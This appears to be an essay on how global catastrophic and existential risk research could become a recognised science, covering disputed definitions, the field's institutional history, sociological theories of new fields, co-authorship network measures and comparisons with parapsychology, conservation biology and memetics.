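# Building a scientific field for global catastrophic risk: journals, conferences, institutes and room for dissent

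## What global catastrophic risk research is and who does it

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide, such as a pandemic that kills one person in ten but from which the survivors recover. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, for example from an asteroid impact, or of a permanent loss that people judge to be of similar size. Most researchers treat existential risks as the extreme end of the larger group. The GCR field includes everyone who researches these risks under either name, inside or outside universities. Existential risk studies is a self-described academic community within that field, centred on a few institutes.

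Global catastrophic risk research is a young, small field. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature, puts its output at around 150 documents a year. The field has institutes, popular books and some attention from governments, but no journal covers all of it, and researchers still disagree about what its two central terms mean.

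### Why the definitions are disputed

The difficulty in defining global catastrophic risk is deciding how much harm is "significant". The term came into use through *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The Oxford research group behind the book, the Future of Humanity Institute, explained how it understood the term on a web page of the same title that year. It considered a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, large enough. The institute saw no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two.

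Readers soon supplied a definition for the book. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, call those figures relatively arbitrary but the most widely used in the field. They also list two alternatives. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit, proposed in 2016 a loss of at least 10% of the world's population. Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2022 a loss of at least 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already been through.

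With eight billion people alive, a 10% threshold means 800 million deaths and a 25% threshold means two billion, which are 80 and 200 times the 2008 figure of 10 million. The choice of threshold determines which past events count as precedents. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population at the time, according to the estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite. It was the worst influenza pandemic on record and the kind of event the Oxford group gave as its example, but it falls below the 10% threshold. Covid-19 killed 7 million people on one count and as many as 20 million on another, so whether it passes the 10 million threshold depends on the count used.

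Recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have not agreed on a definition either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes a risk as catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, whether or not those people die. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh tried to avoid a head count by defining a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. Sundaram and Mani find this definition more meaningful, and it probably is, but nobody knows in advance how much the system can withstand.

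Existential risk raises a harder problem, because its definition contains a value judgement. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

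The first half of that definition is a matter of fact, but the second depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. Bostrom (2013) tied that potential to technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that if people then lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, this would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction through nuclear war. They argue that few people would agree, and that building such a view into the field's basic term mixes its ethics with its measurements.

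In *Endgame Philosophy*, a critic from outside the field attacks Bostrom's ranking of risks, under which genocide is by definition not an existential risk because it strikes one people and not the whole species. Bostrom had partly answered this objection in 2002, when he listed genocide as a terminal risk on the local scale and wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. This answers the charge of indifference, but it doesn't settle whether money and attention should follow the ranking, which is what the critics mostly care about.

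The wide definition still has merit. A definition limited to extinction would leave out a collapse without recovery or a permanent world dictatorship, which many people who reject Bostrom's picture of the future would still consider almost as bad as extinction. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) suggest treating extinction risk and existential risk as separate terms, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does so. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction.

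Philosophers have tried to sharpen the wide definition instead. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to define the catastrophe *ex post*, by how things actually turn out, or *ex ante*, by how far an event worsens humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose that civilisation collapses with a one in ten chance of recovery, and then recovers. It may well have suffered an existential catastrophe in the *ex ante* sense, but not in the *ex post* sense. Anyone who uses the *ex ante* definition must also choose whether to define the loss as one of potential or of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

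The philosopher Émile Torres, whose work Jehn and colleagues summarise, would let the definition vary with the context. That makes risk estimates harder to compare. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes this century at 1 in 10,000. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption that could threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani present the contrast as a sign that Ord's figure is far too low, but the two estimates are for different events, so Ord disagrees with Cassidy and Mani less than the figures suggest.

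### From the atomic scientists to the institutes

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but the idea that humanity might go permanently extinct from natural causes is much newer. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) finds it among nineteenth-century poets and novelists, and dates the first major scientific concern about global catastrophe to the years after the Second World War. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and added the Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and this led to the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs in 1957. The nuclear scientists used the periodical and the conferences mainly to warn the public and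 politicians. According to Sundaram and Mani, the aim was to raise awareness more than to do academic research into pathways to catastrophe or their probabilities.

Bostrom's 2002 paper is the usual starting point for the academic study of these risks as one class. He published it in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* while in the philosophy department at Yale. The paper listed nuclear war, asteroids, engineered pathogens, runaway nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. It also included the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that somebody shuts it down. Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed. He suggested that this was partly because the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, and partly because the subject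 was unavoidably interdisciplinary, speculative and depressing.

The 2008 volume brought together 25 experts, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford in the same month. The institute argued for a single field partly because a large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and disturb the climate. It also argued that attention is scarce, so somebody has to compare the risks in order to divide it among them. A reviewer in the journal *Disaster Prevention and Management*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), remarked that hazard researchers get used to thinking about the unthinkable, though maybe not to the same extent as the book's contributors.

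Sources differ on when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh) places it in 2003, alongside the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*. The institute's own final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), gives 2005 and counts its publications from November of that year. The later date is better supported. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2011 or 2012, depending on the source, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

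Much of this growth came alongside effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The movement expanded after 2009, and many of its members adopted longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to improving the far future. Longtermists consider extinction an especially grave loss because it would also prevent all later generations from existing, so reducing existential risk became one of the movement's main causes. Effective altruism brought researchers, readers and money to the field. By 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, had given the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million, according to Cremer and Kemp.

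The movement and the field are still different. Beard and Torres describe three "waves" of existential risk studies. The first drew on transhumanism, the view that moving beyond present human biology has value. Effective altruism and longtermism shaped the second. The third came out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its scholars study how shocks spread through connected systems and are less interested in ethics. None of the waves has replaced the others, and many scholars have worked in more than one.

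### Who does the work now

University centres are the most visible part of the field, but only a small part of it. Rees, who helped to edit *The Era of Global Risk*, calls Cambridge one of a "still-small number" of universities to have created such a centre. Non-profits also publish a lot of the research. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on food supply after a catastrophe, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is a think tank with a Latin American perspective. Jehn and colleagues found that many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre or the Oxford institute. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of publications. Sundaram and Mani know of no institution in Asia or Africa with an explicit focus on these risks, although Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier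 listed a Global Survivability Institute at Kyoto University.

Other scientists study the same dangers without using the label. Epidemiologists work on pandemics, volcanologists on large eruptions, and climate modellers on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. They are not strictly part of the GCR field, but much of the knowledge about particular hazards comes from them. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this expertise a vital resource and want stronger links to it.

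Surveys of global catastrophic risk (GCR) research can easily overlook researchers who don't use the field's terms. Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature into clusters of documents that cite similar sources, and found none for nuclear war, even though scholars have studied it for about as long as man-made climate change. They collected documents by searching a database for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", which excluded any paper on nuclear winter that contains neither phrase, and they say the relevant literature is much larger than what they collected. The missing cluster is therefore better evidence that people who study nuclear war seldom use the GCR field's terms than it is of how much research on nuclear war exists. Conversely, most of the pandemic papers in the collection use "existential risk" as a general phrase for danger, without Bostrom's meaning.

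Writers on online forums also contribute to the field. In 2006 the Future of Humanity Institute helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it. The Effective Altruism Forum is another regular outlet. Sundaram and Mani report, from evidence they caution is anecdotal, that much of the field's output consists of reports, forum posts and informally shared Google documents, which a standard literature search would miss. Some of this work addresses the same topics as journal papers. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research non-profit Convergence Analysis, sets out to explain what "existential risk" means. A commenter asked whether the writer had seen the commenter's own papers on the topic, one of them in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*.

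### What is missing

Researchers doing this scattered work have few places to meet. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences, possibly new journals, and closer ties with neighbouring disciplines. Cremer and Kemp see a deeper problem. They argue that existing approaches to existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase the danger. They were working at the Oxford institute and the Cambridge centre when they made this criticism, so it is hard to attribute it to outsiders' ignorance.

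More formal structure may help, but it is easy to build badly. If a new journal's editors, reviewers and authors all came from the same four organisations, its peer review might catch few errors that the authors' colleagues had not already caught informally. A forum post that a sceptical volcanologist had criticised line by line could be more reliable, though government ministries would not cite it.

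Government ministries need sources they can cite. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, for example, now requires a report to Congress with expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Whoever prepares that report has to decide which experts to believe, usually without the means to check their reasoning, and will rely on signs such as journals, university posts and peer review. Those signs are useful only if they go with better work. The question is therefore which structures would make research on global catastrophic risk reliable and trusted, rather than only make it look that way.

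## What turns a research area into a recognised science

Writers on global catastrophic risk call their subject a topic, a community, a field and sometimes a science, often without distinguishing the terms. A topic is a question that anyone can work on, such as how much food the world could grow after a very large volcanic eruption. A community is a group of people who read and criticise one another's work. A community becomes a field when its members share enough questions, concepts and methods for a newcomer to learn them and contribute without first getting to know the members. A discipline also controls its own training and jobs, so universities award degrees in it and hire people based on those degrees. Chemistry is a discipline, while quantum computing is a field in which most people have degrees in physics, mathematics or computer science.

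Institutionalisation means creating lasting structures for a research area, such as posts, journals, societies, courses and funding lines. Recognition means that neighbouring sciences, universities and funders accept the area's results as scientific knowledge. A research area can have either without the other. Nuclear winter research has no department or journal of its own, but climate modellers publish it in ordinary scientific journals, and their colleagues debate the results as they would those of any other climate simulation. Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claimed powers, has had journals and laboratories for most of a century, yet most scientists still reject its findings. A donor can fund an institute, a journal and five professorships within a few years, but recognition is harder to buy because it depends on the judgement of scientists who have no obligation to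 the new area.

### How sociologists explain new sciences

In the oldest of the main sociological accounts, *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) argued that ideas grow into a science only once people can make a career of them. They set out to explain why experimental psychology became a lasting science in Germany in the late nineteenth century, when thinkers in Britain and France had many of the same ideas. German physiology had high prestige, but the universities had already filled most of its chairs, so a young physiologist had poor prospects. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific standing. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and physiology, took a chair in philosophy at Leipzig in 1875 and brought the laboratory methods of physiology with him.

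Ben-David and Collins used the term "role hybridisation" for what happens when someone moves into a new role, keeps the methods that gave the old one its status, and so creates a role that nobody held before. Wundt's students could then work as psychologists and train students of their own. In Britain and France, people with the same interests mostly had other roles already and left few trained successors. The historian Dorothy Ross disputed parts of this history in the same journal a year later, and one discipline is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it is easy to check in other fields whether a young person can expect a job doing the work from an employer other than the founder.

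Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins were more interested in how researchers find each other. In 1972 they compared several small groups that had changed their sciences, including the biologists around Max Delbrück, who studied the viruses that infect bacteria and helped to create molecular biology. Such groups typically had an intellectual leader, an organiser and a place where members gathered. Mullins divided their growth into four stages. First, people with related interests work apart. They then form a loose network, writing to each other and trading drafts. In the cluster stage, students and colleagues gather in one or two places, work together intensely and come to see themselves as a group with opponents. Finally, the group becomes a specialty as students take jobs elsewhere, courses and journals appear, and the old intensity fades.

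Griffith and Mullins give training a large role. From 1945 Delbrück's group taught its methods to newcomers, some of them physicists, at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. But Griffith and Mullins chose groups that scientists already remembered as important, so their study doesn't show how many forgotten groups also had leaders, summer courses and team spirit.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new field as something close to a political movement. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised, temporary effort to carry through a programme of intellectual change that other people in the area resist. They offer four propositions about when such movements appear and succeed, and illustrate the theory with successes and failures. A movement is more likely to appear when high-status thinkers are unhappy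 with the main tendencies of their day. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as research money, jobs, data and prestige, and when its members have more places to stay in contact with possible recruits. It also has to present its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already working in the area.

People in the GCR field have taken a practical interest in this theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, and asked who might use such research. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. In his view, "knowledge advances not in spite of politics, but because of it", and the winning ideas are those whose champions build networks and alliances. He thought it largely a mistake to believe that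 the best new ideas drive science.

Frickel's main example was the dispute over climate change in the United States, where people who deny the science organised earlier than the scientists did and succeeded in blocking policy. The example supports his point, but it also shows a weakness in using the theory as a guide, because a movement can follow all four propositions and still be wrong. The theory explains how ideas gain acceptance but can't be used to judge whether they deserve it. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the same theory, describes science as a mix of rationally directed thought and social influences. Muehlhauser presented the propositions only as a starting point. Frickel agreed that case studies do not generalise and wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries.

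Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied the scientists who grant or refuse recognition. He used the term "boundary-work" for their efforts to present some activities as science and others as something else. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who competed with the clergy for public authority and with engineers for public money. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and tested its claims against facts when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he argued against the engineers. Gieryn also described how critics in Edinburgh resisted phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull.

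Gieryn concluded that scientists have no fixed list of criteria for what counts as science, and that they draw the line partly to serve their own interests. That doesn't make the line arbitrary. The Edinburgh anatomists had positions to protect, but the phrenologists were also wrong about skulls. A new field may therefore need more than good work to gain recognition if researchers in neighbouring fields see it as a rival. Complaints about gatekeepers, however, are not evidence that the field's work is good.

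### Measuring when a field forms

These accounts rest on histories of particular groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, looked for something they could count. They built databases of publications for eight fields, had experts in each field check them, and drew a link between any two authors who had ever published together in that field. They then followed how the number of links rose with the number of authors. The results appeared in a journal the next year, in a paper by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*. A simple formula fits the data well:

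links = A × (authors)^α

A is a constant that differs between fields, and the exponent α shows whether a field gets more closely connected as it grows. If A and α are both 1, ten authors have 10 links and a hundred authors have 100. Each link joins two people, so the average author has two co-authors in both cases, and the field has grown without becoming more connected. If A is still 1 but α is 1.25, ten authors have about 18 links and a hundred have about 316, so the average number of co-authors rises from 3.6 to 6.3. Doubling the number of authors multiplies the average number of co-authors by 2^(α−1).

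As the links multiply, the separate teams eventually join into what network scientists call a giant component, in which chains of co-authors connect nearly everyone. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) estimated how many authors each of nine fields had when this happened. The table combines values from the 2008 and 2015 papers, and its third column is calculated from the exponent.

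| Field | Exponent α | Rise in co-authors per author when the field doubles | Authors when the giant component formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 30% | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 28% | 915 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 21% | 6,285 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 13% | 157 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 9% | 61 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 4% | 18 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | about 0% | none formed |

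Bettencourt and Kaiser read the giant component as a sign that a field's authors now share questions, concepts and methods, since people from different groups find it hard to write papers together without them. Quantum computing fits this reading. It grew slightly before 1994 without getting denser, because it had no common framework, and became more connected once it got one. Cold fusion, the failed case, drew hundreds of publications after experimenters in Utah claimed in 1989 to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but its authors stayed in small, separate groups. *Scale-free identity* (2024) compares the change in successful fields to a gas condensing, as isolated teams join into a cohesive network coordinated by an "invisible college" of researchers.

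The measure has weaknesses, some of which its inventors point out. They studied only one failed field, cold fusion, and *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) describes all the evidence as coming from a small group of fields. Very large collections, such as all US patents, can also develop a giant component without being a single field. Bettencourt and Kaiser therefore called rising density necessary for success but possibly not sufficient.

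Even "necessary" looks doubtful for H5N1, or bird flu, whose exponent is 1.05 with a margin of error of 0.03. The virus is real and the research is ordinary virology, yet by this measure the field is close to cold fusion. Bettencourt and Kaiser explain that public concern drove the field's growth, and that it may not yet have produced concepts or techniques that set it apart from research on other influenza strains. Differences in team size also distort the comparison. One paper with ten authors creates 45 links, so one or two medical teams could account for a giant component of 18 people. One of the two papers also counts 604 publications on H5N1 up to 2005, while the other counts 86,885 up to 2011, yet both give the same exponent. Six years of growth can hardly explain that increase, so the researchers probably defined the field much more broadly the second time.

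Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that policies to increase contact between scientists could speed up discovery. But in their own account, shared concepts come first and collaboration follows. A funder who paid for workshops and joint papers might therefore raise the exponent of a field's collaboration network while the field still had no new concepts to share.

### Parapsychology, conservation biology and memetics

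Parapsychology is the standard example of why a science should not be judged by its institutions. J. B. Rhine set up a laboratory at Duke University in the 1930s and began the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937. The Parapsychological Association followed in 1957. In 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the United States, accepted it as an affiliate after the anthropologist Margaret Mead spoke in its favour. The physicist John Wheeler called for its expulsion in 1979, without success. Parapsychology has more of the formal institutions of a science than the GCR field, which has no journal covering its full range.

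None of this won parapsychology scientific acceptance. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council found that 130 years of research gave no scientific justification for believing in parapsychological phenomena. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch had argued in 1979 that critics held parapsychologists to standards they did not apply to other sciences, which is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. Their argument has some merit, but the larger problem was that effects tended to shrink or disappear when other people repeated the experiments with tighter controls.

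In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in a leading psychology journal that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. He had a good reputation and used the normal methods of his discipline, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French then ran one of the experiments three times and found no effect. Many psychologists concluded that their discipline's normal methods let through too many false results.

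Conservation biology is a more encouraging case. Like GCR researchers, its founders wanted to prevent irreversible losses, drew on many disciplines and were open about their values. In 1985 Michael Soulé, a population biologist and one of its main founders, called it a crisis discipline because its practitioners often have to act before they know all the facts. One of the premises he listed for the field was that the diversity of organisms is good. The Society for Conservation Biology was founded the same year, and its journal began in 1987. Universities later opened degree programmes, and governments and charities hired the graduates.

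Soulé and his colleagues were already respected geneticists and ecologists. They used existing tools, population genetics and the theory of how many species an island can support, to estimate how small a population can get before it will probably die out. US agencies needed such estimates because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 obliged them to protect species at risk. Ecologists could also show when the new field's claims were wrong. Daniel Simberloff and others used scientific journals to challenge an early rule that one large reserve saves more species than several small ones. In 2000 Barry Brook and colleagues compared forecasts of population decline with long-term records for 21 animal populations and found the forecasts fairly accurate. Other ecologists doubted that this would hold for species with poor data.

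Memetics had an attractive idea and a journal but lasted only a short time as an organised field. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads from person to person much as genes spread through a population. The online *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005. In its last issue, Bruce Edmonds argued that the comparison with genes had explained and predicted nothing that people could not work out without it. Researchers never agreed on where one meme ends and the next begins, so they had trouble counting memes.

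The underlying topic did better than the journal. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published mathematical models of cultural evolution in 1985 that did not require discrete memes, and anthropologists and biologists later tested such models with experiments and field data. These researchers found university posts in their existing disciplines. The journal's closure was therefore more a symptom of memetics' problem than its cause, and funding from a foundation would have produced more articles without solving it.

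Conservation biology differed most clearly from parapsychology and memetics in that outsiders could check its results and use them for their own purposes. A wildlife agency didn't have to share Soulé's philosophy to use an estimate of extinction risk. Parapsychologists had journals and societies but no results that others could reliably reproduce. Memeticists had few paid posts and no method that others wanted to use. Such differences are easy to find in hindsight, and three cases can't establish a law, but they do suggest that journals and societies help a field much more when it already has usable methods.

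### Applying the conditions to the GCR field

The sociological accounts and the three cases together suggest six conditions for a recognised science: careers, training for newcomers, respected backers with money, shared concepts and methods, results that outsiders can check and use, and acceptance by neighbouring sciences. The GCR field meets some of them well and others hardly at all.

In Ben-David and Collins's terms, the role of GCR researcher exists, but it still depends heavily on the organisations that created it. People can make a living from GCR research, though mostly at a few specialised organisations. Wundt's students could look for posts at universities that had never employed him, whereas a researcher at a GCR institute who wants a permanent university job usually has to compete as a philosopher, a volcanologist or a political scientist. When the Future of Humanity Institute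 closed in 2024, a group of posts disappeared at once.

Training is uneven across the field, and Mullins's stages describe the differences rather well. Research on food supply after a catastrophe looks like his cluster stage. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors publishes most of this work, that the field's founding texts directly inspired it, and that David Denkenberger, one of its leading figures, is one of the two most prolific authors in the whole literature. Elsewhere, researchers often discuss catastrophic risk while focusing mainly on something else, which makes them closer to the scattered individuals of Mullins's first stage. Because parts of the GCR field are at different stages, a new structure that suits one part may be useless to another.

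The field meets most of the conditions set by Frickel and Gross. Martin Rees, a dissatisfied scientist of very high standing and a former president of the Royal Society, helped to found the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy and other donors supplied money, and effective altruism groups at universities gave the movement regular contact with possible recruits. The field is weakest on the fourth proposition, which concerns how well a new field fits the concerns of people already working in neighbouring fields. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) describes a 2020 article by Nathan Sears as one of the first systematic attempts to relate thinking about security to existential risk. The article appeared eighteen years after Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", although security scholars had been writing about nuclear war throughout that period.

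The field also lacks shared concepts and methods, which is a more serious gap. Researchers still dispute its central terms, and Cremer and Kemp list more basic questions that it has not settled, such as how to handle uncertainty and how to compare risks when the evidence for some is much better than for others. Jehn and colleagues cite two reviews that found some of the many methods for estimating the probability of a catastrophe clearly better than others, and criticised existential risk researchers for often relying on the flawed ones. The three waves that Beard and Torres describe have left researchers with different ideas of what a good explanation looks like. By contrast, conservation biologists in 1990 could disagree about reserves and still use the same population model.

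It would be useful to know the field's densification exponent, but Jehn and colleagues' analysis doesn't provide it, because they compared documents by shared references rather than counting co-authors. They have published their data and code, so somebody could start working on it fairly easily. The result would need careful interpretation, since their own nine-author review adds 36 links to a co-authorship network, while a philosopher's single-author book adds none. Forum conversations are not counted either, though Bettencourt and Kaiser expected informal exchanges to show the same pattern if anyone could measure them. I would guess that the exponent is closer to bird flu's than to string theory's, since shared concern, rather than a single discovery, brought most people into the field.

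Parapsychology failed to produce results that outsiders could check and use, and only some GCR research meets that condition well. Researchers can rerun a model of how the food trade would react to a loss of sunlight, change its assumptions and compare it with other models. They can do much less with a single figure for the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Ecologists can check extinction forecasts against hundreds of populations, some of which die out, but researchers who study human extinction have only one population, which has not died out.

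Evidence that outsiders accept the field comes more from governments than from neighbouring sciences. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to produce an assessment for the United States, and the United Nations' Pact for the Future, drafted in 2024, mentions existential risks. Sundaram and Mani thank staff of the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council for helping to draft their review. These are signs of interest, but officials can be interested in a danger without having a view on the quality of the research. It would be stronger evidence if volcanologists or epidemiologists with no ties to the field used its results in their own work.

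### Whether the field is "firmly established"

Jehn and colleagues conclude that GCR research is "now firmly established as a research field". They base this on the large number of documents that appear each year and the wide range of topics. The annual count rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although both figures include some papers that mention the subject only in passing.

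A growing literature is weak evidence of an established science. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) describes how an exciting finding can draw in many scientists and produce a burst of papers that dies away when nobody can confirm the finding. Its examples include cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water from the 1960s that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. The cold fusion database held 871 publications, not far below the 1,105 documents that Jehn and colleagues selected for their review. Ackermann contrasts such bursts with literatures that grow through sustained publication. The GCR field has sustained publication for more than twenty years, but this is also weak evidence, because parapsychology has done the same.

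The range of topics, which includes asteroids, pandemics and the ethics of digital minds, could mean that global catastrophic risk is one broad field or several topics that share a phrase. Roughly half of the documents that Jehn and colleagues first collected were not connected to the main group through shared references, partly because the database had missing or incorrect reference lists. Their review also describes the field as "partially isolated" from other research communities.

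All the people who sorted the documents had experience in the field, so their verdict does not show how scientists in neighbouring fields judge it. The review did, however, appear in *Earth System Dynamics*, a journal run by Earth scientists, after two anonymous referees had read it, which is a small form of recognition. It is reasonable to call the field "established" if that means it has a lasting literature and some organisations of its own, but the evidence does not show that other scientists accept its results.

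Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, were more cautious. They described existential risk studies as "interdisciplinary and idiosyncratic" and at a crossroads, and wanted the field to reflect on how it defines itself "as a community, as a science, and as a project pursuing change". Their fourth question was how it can pursue a coherent scientific approach. They gave no definitive answer but set out to explore why people might answer differently, leaving disciplinary direction and pluralism open for debate. Sundaram also co-wrote the 2025 review. The two positions are compatible because a field can last without being coherent.

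How much coherence a science needs is debatable. Conservation biologists shared a set of models, which made their work easier for outsiders to judge. Climate science manages with less unity of method. Its researchers range from physicists to economists, and regular assessment reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change bring their results together. Jehn and colleagues suggest similar reports for GCR research. These could show where researchers agree, but they need a body of checkable results to assess. A report that averaged guesses about extinction would make those guesses seem more reliable than they are.

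Sustainability science may be the fairest comparison for size and breadth. It also grew out of a public concern and draws on many disciplines, and it had more than 6,000 authors before most of them formed one connected network. The GCR field is much smaller, so it could lack unity because it is still young, or because its members want different things from it. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) used a participatory exercise to get the community to reflect on its aims and how to judge its progress. People who want to reduce risk will answer differently from those who want to explain it. A campaigner, for example, may count a change in the law as progress even if the risk estimate behind it was poor.

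The parts of the field could also gain recognition separately. Research on food after a catastrophe could become a specialty within food science, while philosophers judge the ethics and volcanologists judge the eruption forecasts. The name "global catastrophic risk" might then matter less, much as the study of cultural evolution continued after the journal of memetics closed. Work that compares risks would suffer, because no neighbouring discipline has a strong reason to do it or the expertise to check it.

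## Whether unprecedented risks need different scientific incentives

Universities and journals give researchers little reason to compare catastrophic risks. Adrian Currie (2019), in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, thinks the mismatch goes deeper. Currie, a philosopher of science who was then at the Cambridge centre, argues that the rewards of a normal scientific career discourage the kind of research that existential risk requires. His argument runs as follows:

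1. The typical existential risk is unprecedented, complex and improbable.
2. A community that studies such risks has to search widely among possible answers.
3. Scientists' careers and funding mostly reward narrow searches.
4. The field therefore needs different rewards, chosen to suit its subject and evidence.

Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given the difficulties of the subject. He thinks narrow searches may be the best strategy for most subjects, so he does not want every science to change. He leaves open which reforms would help existential risk research.

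Currie has good grounds for calling the subject difficult. Asteroids and volcanoes leave traces in the ground, and humans have survived them for about 100,000 years, which offers some reassurance about the next century. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no such record. An extreme solar flare that knocked out satellites would disrupt trade, transport, health care and politics at once, and each would affect the others, so researchers can't study them separately. Researchers also don't know which dangers they have overlooked. Currie admits that this description fits some risks better than others, and it fits asteroids rather badly because astronomers can count them.

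### Hot and cold searches

Currie calls narrow searches cold and wide ones hot, because a hot molecule moves over a wider range. One of his examples is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect odd numbers and guess that 9 comes next, and a cold search stays close to expectations like this. But the next number is 11 if the rule is odd numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves, and 2 if the numbers are the decimal digits of 359/2645. Someone doing a hot search gives less weight to expectations and tries distant answers sooner, even ones that have failed before.

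Volcano researchers face the same choice between refining existing work and exploring ideas further from it. They might improve the estimate of how often super-eruptions happen. In 2021, Lara Mani and two colleagues instead argued that a moderate eruption could cause a global catastrophe if it struck near busy shipping lanes or undersea cables.

Currie measures how far an idea is from what the searcher already believes, so an idea that seems wild to outsiders can come from a cold search. Bostrom's suggestion in 2002 that somebody might shut down our simulated universe was far from what most scientists expected. But a researcher who has read Bostrom for ten years and writes another paper on superintelligence is doing a cold search, because the paper stays near what they already believe.

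Cautious researchers will still explore a wide range of ideas as a group if they start from different assumptions. In Kevin Zollman's network model, scientists who see fewer of one another's results continue to test more options. Bold researchers may learn little as a group if they keep no record of what others have tried.

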